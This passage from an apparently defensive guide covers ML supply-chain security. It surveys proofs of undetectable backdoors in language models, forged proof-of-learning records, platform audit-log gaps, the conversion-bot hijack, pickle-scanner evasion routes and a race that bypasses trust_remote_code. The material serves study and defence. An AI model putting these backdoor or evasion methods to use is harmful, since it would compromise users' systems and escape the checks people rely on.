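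*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) contains the only one of these proofs that covers language models. It assumes that the trainer passes every model, backdoored or not, through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. A trainer could then hide a backdoor in any neural network, even from someone who reads the weights. For language models, the proof also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. An obfuscated model on Hugging Face would also look strange before anyone tested it.

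### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. One method, called smoothing, averages the model's answers over many copies of an input, each slightly altered by added noise. The 2022 paper proves that this protects against alterations much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that needs larger alterations. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can also defeat smoothing by corrupting the answers to every input near a chosen one, so that the user averages only corrupted answers.

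Their alternative is to query the model on random inputs instead of nearby ones. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* (wrapping round to zero at *n*, as a clock does at twelve) and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute *x + y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x + u* and *y − u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so one attempt fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with fresh values of *u* and taking the majority answer makes failure very unlikely. Corrupting the program's answer to *x + y* would not help an attacker, because the user almost never submits that sum directly.

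The method works because addition follows a rule that relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. No such rule is known for customers' questions about leaking meters, so the method doesn't extend to the water company's assistant. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models.

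The company could also leave the model unchanged and check each message as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger and changes the model's answer to it, while changing almost none of the model's other answers. The defender then sees one model and one input, and has to say whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who could choose it could hide it too easily.

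With unlimited computing power, the defender wins reliably only if the share of inputs on which the attacker changes the answer is much smaller than 1/*v*, where *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of that type can label in every possible combination. More flexible models are therefore harder to defend. With realistic computing power, defence is possible for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn, and decision trees of moderate size are especially easy to defend. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for general circuits of moderate size, so no efficient defence is guaranteed to work for every program a neural network might implement.

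The team's own fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor in the base model either. The 2022 paper proves that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent changes nothing. A team would soon notice that such a model can't learn, but an attacker would presumably need to protect only the part that holds the backdoor. Most natural versions of the signature check already survive this kind of training.

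### Re-running parts of a training run

If inspecting the finished model isn't enough, an auditor can check how it was trained. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a record that lets someone else repeat selected parts of a training run. They intended it for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking work sent out to untrusted machines.

1. The trainer records the starting weights and how it generated them. If the run starts from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
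2. At each training step, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The trainer logs which examples were in the batch, a digest of them, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. Every *k* steps, the trainer saves the weights. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
4. The trainer encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it.
5. The verifier chooses some of the checkpoints. From each one it checks the digests of the data and repeats the next *k* steps.
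6. The verifier accepts a segment if its own result, *W′*, is close enough to the next saved checkpoint, *W*, which means that *d(W′, W) ≤ δ* for some measure of distance *d* and tolerance *δ*.

Suppose the water company trains on its forty thousand rows three times in batches of 20, which takes 6,000 steps. If it saved a checkpoint of its five-gigabyte model every 100 steps, it would store 60 copies, or 300 gigabytes. To reduce the work of verification, Jia and colleagues propose re-running only the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect a forger's shortcuts to cause large changes. If the verifier checks the two segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data, it repeats 600 steps, a tenth of the run.

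The verifier needs the tolerance *δ* because two honest runs rarely give identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, (100 million + 1) − 100 million gives 0, while (100 million − 100 million) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split a sum among many small units, and the order in which the partial results arrive can vary between runs. Using different hardware or software libraries adds further differences. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences can grow, which limits how many steps can separate the checkpoints. Digests can't be used for this comparison because they don't show how close two sets of weights are.

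The check on a training run's starting point can also miss a backdoor. Jia and colleagues use a standard statistical test to see whether the initial weights fit the distribution that the trainer claims. The cosine backdoor of 2022 is hidden in random numbers of this kind, and under its assumptions no efficient test can find it.

### Why forged records pass

Jia and colleagues argued from their analysis and experiments that forging a training record takes at least as much computation as training the model. A year later, all seven of them and Congyu Fang showed that this was wrong in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They produced forgeries that passed verification and took much less computation than training the model.

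The main weakness is the tolerance. Fang and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, in which a forger who has only the final weights and the training data invents a series of closely spaced checkpoints leading up to those weights. The forger then alters the data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, its result lands within *δ* of the next checkpoint, even though the forger never trained from one to the other. Fang and colleagues found that this attack works only when the verification settings are loose. One of Zhang's experiments allowed the weights to be 10 per cent off after 100 steps, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues cut both numbers tenfold. Their own forgeries worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation.

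Checking only the largest updates creates a second weakness. A forger who knows this rule can include a few large, valid updates for the verifier to check and leave the invalid ones among the small updates, which nobody re-runs. Re-running every update would prevent this, but it would take about as much computation as training.

Fang and colleagues suggest a fairly simple remedy for part of the first problem, which is to make the tolerance depend on the size of the updates. If the tolerance is fixed at 3 and an update has length 1, the verifier will accept an update of the same length in the opposite direction, because the two end points are only 2 apart. If the distance between the claimed and the repeated update has to be smaller than the length of either one, their directions must differ by less than 60 degrees. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove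 that it would stop new ones, because nobody has a precise account of how hardware noise behaves during training. It is also an open question whether knowing the final weights always lets a forger produce a valid record with less computation.

A more basic problem is that proof-of-learning may not deter supply-chain attackers. It aims to make forgery take at least as much work as training, which would deter someone who wants credit for a stolen model, but an attacker who wants to pass off a poisoned model as clean may be willing to do that much work. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid log as a sequence of weights and batches in which each training step reproduces the next weights to within a tolerance, and this definition does not limit a model to one valid log.

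### Proving which data went in

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which the trainer has to convince a verifier that a declared dataset produced the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes tools of this kind as ways to check that particular records were in the training set, even when the trainer can't share the raw data. It also says the trainer should commit to the data in advance, because statistical tests on a finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that it trained on a given record.

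Their own system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes a Merkle root or similar commitment to the dataset and declares the training program. A checkable rule then picks the batches. For each step, the trainer proves that the update to a LoRA adapter follows from the batch and the declared settings, then combines the proofs into one. The system uses fixed-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result, so it needs no tolerance for hardware noise. It also replaces some functions with approximations that are easier to prove. The resulting models had 2 to 3 per cent higher perplexity, the usual measure of error in predicting text.

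For adapters with an inner dimension of 8 or 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens, Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step. At that rate, proving the water company's 6,000 steps one after another would take between 28 and 52 hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The abstract gives no model size with these figures, so they are a poor guide to how much computation a larger model would need. The paper's discussion of earlier work also includes irrelevant material on Wi-Fi gesture recognition and lung monitoring, so it would be sensible to wait until someone else reproduces the numbers before relying on them.

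Even a perfect proof of this kind only shows that the trainer followed the recorded procedure. Like a digest or a signature, it would still be valid if someone had poisoned fifty of the forty thousand rows, and a verifier who re-ran the training would reproduce the poisoned updates too. Somebody still has to read the rows or trust the people who can add them. The proof does stop the company from later presenting a cleaned-up dataset as the one it used, so an investigator who suspects the model knows which rows to read.

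## What shared platforms log and how much of it teams use

Proofs and signatures can only protect records that exist. The water company keeps its models on Hugging Face and its code on GitHub. Suppose it also uses Weights & Biases (W&B), an experiment tracker that stores the settings, results and files of training runs, and trains its models on SageMaker, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). All four keep logs, but they cover different events, and a team of six may not have paid for the plan that lets it read them. The table compares these logs and draws mainly on Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* and the equivalent documentation from GitHub, W&B and AWS.

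| Service | Changes to files | Reads and downloads | How long entries last | Who can read the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not in the audit log, only in each repository's version history | Daily totals; single requests as a paid extra | No stated period; an export holds the latest 100,000 events | Organisation administrators on Team and Enterprise plans |
| GitHub | Pushes | Clones and fetches, but not browsing on the website | 180 days for an enterprise, but seven for Git events | Organisation or enterprise owners; no Git events on Free and Team plans |
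| W&B | Creation and deletion of stored files | Reads of stored files and projects | Depends on the customer's own copies | Organisation administrators; on the shared cloud, only with an Enterprise plan |
| SageMaker | Requests that start jobs or create endpoints | Queries to a deployed model, if someone switches this on | 90 days in the console, longer in the customer's own storage | Whoever the account's administrators allow |

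### What the logs leave out

Hugging Face's audit log mostly covers administration. It records people joining or changing roles, repositories being created or deleted, and changes to settings, secrets, jobs and billing. Each entry gives the person, action, time, location and an anonymised IP address. Hugging Face says its published list covers every event type in the log, and that list contains no commits, pushes or downloads. So even if the Welsh adapter's owner had paid for the log, it would not have recorded the substitution in January. The owner would have had to check the adapter's version history, which anyone who can read the repository can see.

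The name on a commit does not reliably show who pushed it. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Repo access with multiple HF accounts* explains that the user name set in Git is unrelated to the token that authorises a push, so a thief can push with a stolen token and put somebody else's name on the commit. *Hugging Face Audit Logs*, a guide from RunReveal, which collects logs for security teams, shows that audit entries can include the last four characters of the token used. Those characters would help to identify a stolen token, but only for the administrative events that the log covers.

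The official list may also be incomplete. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* says the audit log records every upload to and download from a bucket (plain file storage without version history), but the list has no event names for either. RunReveal mentions a category of login-token activity that isn't on the list. A team that depends on any of these events should trigger it and check that it appears in the export.

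Hugging Face records downloads separately, in *Publisher Analytics*. Customers on the Team and Enterprise plans get daily totals for each model and dataset, which include repeat downloads by the same user. Customers on the most expensive plan, Enterprise Plus, can pay extra for a record of each request, with the time, the country, the software used and an irreversibly scrambled user or IP address. The adapter's owner could use these records to estimate how many people downloaded it between January and March. However, the listed columns don't include the file or revision, and the owner can't work out whom to warn from the scrambled identifiers.

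GitHub's log is better at showing who changed or copied code, but it keeps records of pushes and clones for only a week. If an attack on the water company's training code went unnoticed for ten weeks, the record of who pushed and cloned at the time would be long gone. Streaming the log to a separate system is off by default, so GitHub strongly recommends setting it up before an incident. API requests appear only in the streamed copy, and only if the enterprise has also turned on logging for them. A small company whose organisation isn't part of a GitHub enterprise can't stream the log.

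GitHub keeps the output of build jobs for 90 days by default and up to 400 for private repositories. But GitHub warns that these logs capture only the text a job prints, so they won't show a tampered package quietly sending the pipeline's token to another server. GitHub also destroys its own build machines after each job, so investigators can't examine them later. Someone can also delete a job's log, but the audit log records the deletion.

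Of the four services, W&B keeps the most useful record of who used a particular file. It logs each read of an artifact, which is its term for a stored and versioned file such as a dataset or model. An entry can include the file's digest and the reader's email and IP address. If the team had stored the Welsh adapter there, an engineer who knew the bad file's digest could have listed everyone who fetched the file. Customers who run W&B themselves get a copy of the log in their own storage every ten minutes. On the shared cloud, an administrator has to request the entries, with each request covering at most seven days, and W&B doesn't collect them for public projects.

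SageMaker's log can be used to check whether a training job really took place. According to AWS's *Logging and monitoring*, every request to start a job creates an entry by default that records who made it and whether that was a person with temporary credentials or another AWS service. AWS also records the source address and the time, and can send an event when a job's status changes. The console shows 90 days of history, according to course notes from KodeKloud, so a team that wants older entries needs to have them delivered to its own storage. The main exception to default logging is queries to a deployed model, which AWS logs only if the customer chooses to.

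### The bot that everyone trusted

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, describes a case in which a good record of who made a change would have been misleading. Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch models saved with pickle into the safer safetensors format. When a user entered a repository's name, the service downloaded and converted the model, and an official account called SFconvertbot opened a pull request with the new file. The user didn't have to own the repository, so a stranger could cause the official account to send a pull request to a model's owner.

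The conversion service had to open each pickle file to convert it, which ran any code inside. When HiddenLayer submitted a model containing harmless test code, the code ran on the machine that hosted the service. The same machine held the bot's access token. HiddenLayer confirmed that its code could contact an outside server but did not take the token. An attacker who took it could have opened pull requests as the bot on any repository.

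An attacker might also have been able to change the service itself, so that it altered every model it converted afterwards. HiddenLayer tested this on an imitation of the service it built on Hugging Face, and the change remained after a refresh. This makes the second attack plausible, though the evidence is less direct than for the first.

As a safeguard, the service stopped if the converted file's size differed from the original's by more than 1 per cent. But the check ran in the same program that opened the hostile file, so HiddenLayer's code could disable it. Even a working check would have missed altered weights, because changing their values doesn't change the file's size.

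The repository's owner would have seen a pull request from the bot's official account, offering a safer version of the model in a large file that nobody can read by eye. A forged pull request would have looked the same, and the new file's digest would have differed from the original's in both cases. HiddenLayer found that the bot's pull request was the only one Google had accepted on one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. Google had rejected another pull request that only changed the README, the page describing the model.

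HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot. Among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, those that had accepted the bot's changes had a combined 16.3 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google image model and didn't claim that anyone had exploited the weakness, though it raised the possibility. The figures show how much damage a hijacked bot could have done and how readily large organisations accepted the bot's changes.

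An owner can check an old pull request from the bot by repeating the conversion to safetensors on an isolated machine and comparing the weights. Unlike conversion to GGUF, this conversion does not change their values, so any difference needs an explanation.

OWASP recommends the SF_Convertbot scanner but doesn't explain what it checks. A script that searches for the bot's name can list the repositories that accepted its changes, which gives investigators a starting point. The script would work poorly as an alert because it would flag legitimate conversions as well as forged ones. It would also miss attackers who used a different account or altered the weights after a legitimate conversion.

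Hugging Face has since made stolen tokens less useful in ordinary build pipelines. Since 8 June 2026, pipelines on GitHub, GitLab and similar services have been able to publish without a stored token, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). In the process described in Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the pipeline presents a short-lived token, issued by its own provider, that identifies the code repository, branch and job. If these match what the model's owner has approved, Hugging Face returns a token that expires after an hour and can write to only one repository. The push then appears under a system user with a reference to the pipeline that made it, which is better evidence than a name that anyone can set in Git.

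Trusted publishing wouldn't have prevented the 2024 attack, because an owner has to approve a trusted publisher in advance and the conversion bot offered changes to repositories whose owners had never heard of it. The feature also creates a new event to monitor, since anyone with write permission can add a publisher. Someone who stole a token with that permission could approve their own pipeline and keep access after the owner cancels the token. Hugging Face logs the addition of a publisher.

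### Five alerts for the water company

The team can get most of its early warnings from webhooks, which are messages that a platform sends to an address of the user's choice when something happens. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains that a user can watch any repository, including other people's, so the team doesn't need the adapter owner's cooperation. The rules below combine webhooks with Hugging Face and GitHub audit logs.

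| Raise an alert when | Field to check | Harmless events that also set it off |
|---|---|---|
| A weights file changes and no training job produced the new one | `newSha` in a Hugging Face webhook, compared with the team's job log | An engineer uploads a repaired file by hand; the job log arrives late |
| A branch or tag moves in a repository that the build uses | `oldSha` and `newSha` in a Hugging Face webhook | The publisher corrects a typo, or keeps a tag called "latest" |
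| An account outside the team, including a familiar bot, opens a pull request | `discussion.author` in a Hugging Face webhook | A volunteer improves the documentation; a bot offers another file format |
| Someone overrides the rules protecting a code branch | `action` in GitHub's audit log, with the value `protected_branch.policy_override` | An administrator makes an urgent repair while the reviewer is on holiday |
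| Someone lets a new pipeline publish a model | `type` in Hugging Face's audit log | The team moves its training code to another repository |

The first rule takes the most work to implement. The webhook gives the hash of a branch before and after a change, but Hugging Face's documentation shows no list of changed files. A script has to fetch that list, ignore changes to text, and look up the digest of each new weights file in the job log. If the script checked only that some training job had finished in the past hour, an attacker could pass the check by uploading a file within an hour of any job finishing.

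Suppose the team's model repository receives 200 commits a year, of which 150 edit documentation, 46 come from training jobs and four are manual uploads. Alerting on every commit would produce 200 alerts a year, while the first rule would produce four, few enough for someone to ask a colleague about each one. The rule would still miss an attacker who controlled the pipeline, because the job log would then contain the malicious file's digest.

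The second rule would have caught the January substitution on the Friday evening, more than two days before the pipeline fetched the new adapter. Opening a pull request also creates a reference and triggers the webhook, even if nobody merges the change, so the script should ignore everything except the branches and tags that the build uses. The script would also need rewriting if the owner moved the adapter to a storage bucket. Buckets have no commits, and Hugging Face reports a replacement file as an addition, so a script looking for modified files would find none.

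The third rule treats a bot as an unknown account every time it opens a pull request. This would produce too many alerts on a popular model, but the water company's repositories get few pull requests. Each alert should trigger the weight comparison described above, because checking whether the account is genuine would not have exposed a hijacked bot.

The last two rules depend on logs that only administrators can read. The company's GitHub organisation can't stream its log, so an owner would have to open it and search for overrides, perhaps every Monday. That is closer to auditing than monitoring, and an attacker who overrides the rules on a Tuesday would have six days before anyone looks. The fifth rule requires a paid Hugging Face plan and a script that regularly fetches the export. RunReveal's service fetches it every five minutes.

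Changes to the platforms can also break such rules without anyone noticing. Until 16 June 2026, for example, Hugging Face recorded every change to an organisation's settings under the same event name. A newer edition of its *Audit Logs* lists separate names for later changes, such as one for switching off two-factor authentication. A script that still searched for the old name would stop raising alerts, and the team might assume nothing was wrong. Running a harmless test event through each rule every few months would reveal the failure.

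Each Hugging Face webhook can send up to 1,000 messages in 24 hours, which is plenty for the water company but could be too few for someone watching a busy organisation. Webhooks belong to personal accounts rather than organisations, so the alerts might stop when the engineer who set them up leaves. The team should also set the optional webhook secret, because without it anyone who discovers the receiving address can send fake events and bury a real alert among them.

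### Most public projects don't fix a revision

An alert that an adapter has changed is of limited use to a team that doesn't know which revision it is running, and public code suggests that many teams don't know. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel found 1,668 repositories that use Hugging Face's Transformers library among the 50,000 top open-source repositories on GitHub. They then used a program to scan the source code, without executing it, for lines that load a model, tokenizer, dataset or single file from the hub.

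Hinds and Kammel count a line as safe only if it gives the full hash of a revision. Leaving the revision out is unsafe, and so is naming a branch such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0.0", because whoever controls the repository can make either of them point to different files. By this standard, 1,618 repositories were unsafe, 48 were partly safe and two were safe. Hinds and Kammel summarise this as 99 per cent of repositories having the problem. The wholly unsafe repositories make up 97 per cent of the sample, or 99.9 per cent with the partly safe ones included.

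The strict definition suits an attack in which somebody takes over the model's repository, but it groups teams that chose a particular version with teams that download whatever is newest. Counting the two separately would give a better measure of carelessness.

The sample of popular public repositories is a bigger reason for caution. Some may contain tutorials, tests and examples, where developers often want the newest revision. Others are libraries that load whatever model their users ask for, so they have no single hash to specify. The study shows that developers very rarely fix a revision in the public code that others copy from, and more careful counting would be unlikely to reverse that. Companies could be more or less careful in their private deployment code, so the study doesn't show that 97 per cent of LLM applications are exposed.

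Hinds and Kammel also wrote a check for Bandit, a free program that searches Python code for security problems. The check flags any loading line without a full hash. If the water company ran it on every proposed change, the download script would have to name the exact revision of the base model and the adapter. To update either one, an engineer would have to edit the script and a colleague would have to approve the edit. The script's history would show who chose each revision and when, even after GitHub deleted the record of the push. The engineer in March could have used that history to find which builds used the malicious adapter.

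## Laboratory tests of file scanners and log-based detectors

By fixing a revision, the water company knows which adapter it is running, but not whether that adapter is safe to load. The usual precaution is to scan a pickle file before loading it. Hugging Face scans the pickle files on its hub, and several free scanners can do the same on a user's own machine. These scans check for code that could attack the computer, so they don't cover backdoors in the weights.

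### How a scanner reads a pickle file

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions in a pickle file into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name, invocation instructions call it, and alteration instructions change an existing object. A legitimate adapter may need all three, for example to fetch the function that rebuilds a block of numbers, call it and store the result. A malicious file can use the same instructions to fetch and call a function that runs system commands.

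Most scanners use static analysis, meaning they read the instructions without executing them. They collect the names of imported functions and compare them with a list. ModelScan has a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. Fickling has an allowlist of functions known to be safe, and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list. If a function is on neither list, users of the hub have to judge it for themselves.

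*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains why denylists, allowlists and user review all have trouble. Python's libraries contain many harmless-sounding functions that call a dangerous one internally, and no denylist covers them all. Allowlists produce false alarms because machine-learning libraries keep adding functions that legitimate models need. Leaving the decision to users also works poorly, because people who keep seeing unfamiliar but harmless function names eventually stop reading them.

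Some functions don't belong on either list. Python's `getattr` looks up a named part of an object, and both harmless models and attackers use it. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, therefore simulates loading without executing the risky steps, then analyses how the file would use each function, including the arguments. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a different defence, a restricted loader that works out from a library's source code which functions a particular class of model needs, and stops loading if the file tries to use any other.

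### Running the file and recording what it does

Another way to judge a file is to load it on an isolated machine and record its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An attacker can't hide from this method just by choosing an unfamiliar function, because a program that steals a password file still has to open it.

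The difficulty is that loading an honest model can also produce thousands of system calls. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a detector called ModelShield that tries to separate the model's actions from everything else on the machine:

1. It replaces the library's loading functions with versions that give each load an identifier.
2. A probe inside the Linux kernel attaches this identifier to the system calls that follow, including those of any new process that the load starts.
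3. If the format allows it, ModelShield also runs the model on an invented input, because some malicious code waits until somebody uses the model.
4. It compares the resulting sequences with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

ModelShield's pattern for data theft requires a program to open a sensitive file, read it, connect to an outside address and send roughly as many bytes as it read. The comparison allows for encoding, so reading 3,000 bytes could match sending 4,000. Requiring all four events reduces false alarms, because machine-learning libraries sometimes open sensitive files for harmless reasons. However, ModelShield can miss a file whose code reads a secret and does nothing else during the test.

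*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, which lists the actions that a library should perform while loading, using or training a model, and treats any other action as suspicious. RE-MOAT can therefore flag an attack that nobody has described before, provided the attack performs an action on the machine that isn't on the list.

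Running files takes longer than reading them. ModelShield's median time was 12.3 seconds per model, while the four static scanners in the same comparison had medians of 2.5 seconds or less. Running a file also reveals only what it does during the test. Malicious code may do nothing in the test if it needs a particular input, a later date, a missing software package or a Windows computer.

### Seven tools on the same files

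PickleBall's developers published a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files. Ali and Case ran ModelShield and four static scanners on it and compared them with PickleBall and DynaHug, an earlier runtime detector.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files detected (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist enforced during loading | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
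| ModelAudit | Denylist and signs of known vulnerabilities | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelShield | Patterns of system calls | 47 (56%) | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| DynaHug | Anomaly detection on system calls | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |

PickleScan had the best balance of the two error rates. Its 16 false alarms were the same as ModelScan's, which came from treating `getattr` as dangerous. PickleBall stopped every attack, but it blocked legitimate users of some models more often than others. Qin and colleagues note that it refused 36 of the 51 YOLO models, which recognise objects in images.

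Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, one contained no attack and had the wrong label. Nine needed Windows or software missing from the test machine, and ModelShield caught five of them once Ali and Case had installed the missing packages. Another four failed before they could do anything. The other 23 ran without any behaviour that Ali and Case consider malicious, and 16 of those only printed text.

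Ali and Case argue that none of these misses was a classification error, because ModelShield did not let through any harmful pattern it encountered. That is a reasonable defence of the classifier, but a hub might still want an alert about a model that prints a message on loading. The message shows that the file can run its author's code, and the next revision could do something worse.

RE-MOAT had no misses or false alarms on 334 files from PickleBall's collection, or on 31 demonstration attacks and 77,974 models from Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues count behaviour as an attack only if it aims to compromise the computer, so part of the gap between RE-MOAT's and ModelShield's results may come from different definitions of an attack.

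DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in its own benchmark and flagged about seven (0.7 per cent) of the 959 harmless ones. An independent test would be more convincing, because the benchmark includes a type of attack that Qin and colleagues discovered while looking for weaknesses in older scanners.

A scanner's measured false alarm rate also depends on which harmless files are tested. PickleScan flagged 6 per cent of the harmless files in PickleBall's collection, but 25 per cent (177 of 706) in a sample that Qin and colleagues used. That sample seems to consist of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that it had labelled unsafe. These were probably harder to judge than a random selection, so neither percentage is PickleScan's general false alarm rate.

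### Attacks designed to get past scanners

A scanner can fail to find the pickle data, or find it but fail to flag it as dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan, ModelScan and two scanning services on Hugging Face for each failure separately.

Model files often wrap pickle data in archives or compression. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five common libraries can reach pickle data while loading a file. They tested each route with the same obvious attack, a direct request to run a system command, and all four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22.

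For the second test they used plain pickle files, which all four scanners can read, and 133 less familiar functions that an attacker could misuse. The best scanner, from the security company Protect AI, missed 89 per cent of these functions, and the others missed nearly all. Liu and colleagues also found nine kinds of malformed file that load normally but make scanning software stop with an error, and seven got past every scanner. The water company's pipeline should therefore reject any file whose scan doesn't finish, rather than treat the absence of a warning as a pass.

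These results show that the scanners had large gaps, but they don't include false alarm rates, so a program that flagged every file would have scored perfectly.

Protect AI updated its scanner after Liu and colleagues reported their findings, but some gaps are hard to close. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo, its toolkit for building models, but postponed fixing another because it couldn't do so without making the application unusable. NeMo also switches off the restriction on pickle files that newer versions of PyTorch apply by default.

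Ali and Case later tested newer scanners on 25 attacks from Liu and colleagues' work. PickleScan caught 11 of the 15 that relied on which function they called and 3 of the 10 that relied on the loading route. ModelAudit, the best static scanner in the test, caught 14 of the 15 and 5 of the 10. The 15 functions included some of the most familiar dangerous ones in Python, so PickleScan's 11 is a poor measure of how much it had improved. ModelShield, a runtime detector, caught all 25, but every sample tried to access a private key, which a runtime detector can observe.

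Scanners for other formats have similar problems. A saved TensorFlow model is a graph of operations, and some operations meant for other purposes, such as debugging, can also read files or send data. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) used a language model to search TensorFlow's source code for such operations, and built two demonstration attacks from the results. They argue that scanners miss this kind of abuse because they match names without analyzing what an operation can do. They propose using a language model to examine the sequence of operations, such as reading a file and then sending data, but report no detection or false alarm rate for this method.

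Ali and Case's comparison shows why such a detector also needs testing on harmless models. ModelScan and ModelAudit warned about some of the four TensorFlow attacks tested. But they gave identical warnings for harmless models that contained the same operations, so Ali and Case didn't count the warnings as detections.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested which safety labels Hugging Face would show its users. With the company's permission, they uploaded seven malicious and four harmless files. Hugging Face ran four scanners and displayed the most severe verdict. It labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The seventh never got a final label because a scan remained in the queue. Hugging Face also labelled two of the harmless files "Unsafe", apparently because they contained a Lambda layer, which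 can hold custom Python code.

Eleven files are too few for a useful error rate, but the "Safe" labels still show a design problem. Both files used a format called skops, which none of the scanners supported, so "Not scanned" would have been accurate. The wording matters because 39 of the 53 experienced users surveyed for the same paper said they would be more comfortable loading a model if it came from a hub with scanners.

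### From a test collection to a public hub

A detection rate depends on the attacks as much as on the scanner. Fickling caught 2 of the 84 malicious files in PickleBall's collection, mainly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives, but it caught all 15 of the function-based attacks. A hub's operators need to know which kinds of attack to expect before they can use either result to predict Fickling's performance.

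A fixed collection of files also can't reproduce how attackers adapt. The main static scanners are free, so an attacker can test a file before uploading it and keep changing it until no scanner flags it. But attacks that researchers invent can still be realistic. Ali and Case found a malicious model on Hugging Face that used one of the loading routes Liu and colleagues had published, and they believe this was the first documented case outside a laboratory.

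Testing on a small sample can also understate the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1.2 per cent of harmless files has about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 252 of them (0.988²⁵² ≈ 0.05). ModelShield's perfect score is therefore compatible with roughly 120 false alarms per 10,000 harmless uploads. Malicious models are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. In a sample of 10,000 models from public platforms, the static scanners together flagged 565, of which eight were malicious.

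### A safety check 0.3 seconds before the download

All these rates apply only if the user loads the same files that the scanner or safety check examined. In *FaceHugger*, a report from the security company Zafran, Zaban and Shani (2026) found a case where the files were not the same.

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It is supposed to run Python code from a model's repository only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. To enforce this, the library first downloaded the model's configuration file and checked whether it called for custom code, then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. If the user hadn't fixed a revision, each request fetched the latest one at that moment. Someone who changed the repository between the two requests could make the library check a clean revision and run code from a malicious one.

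Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests. A vulnerability database entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), lists it as about 0.5 seconds. Targeting one chosen download would be impractical, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could repeatedly add and revert malicious code and occasionally catch someone. With a 0.3-second gap and 10,000 first-time downloads spread evenly over a day, each change would catch an average of 0.035 downloads (10,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400), or about one for every 29 changes.

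These changes could leave plenty of evidence. An ordinary revert keeps the earlier revision in the version history and adds a new one that undoes it. Afterwards, a visitor sees clean files and a scan of the newest revision finds nothing, but an auditor who reads the history finds the malicious revision followed by its reversal.

The evidence may not survive, because someone who controls a repository can rewrite its history, as Zaban and Shani mention when describing a similar flaw in the Transformers library. The water company's second alert rule would help, since the webhook sends the old and new hashes to a separate system whenever a branch moves. Dozens of brief changes and reversals would stand out in that record even if the attacker had removed them from the repository.

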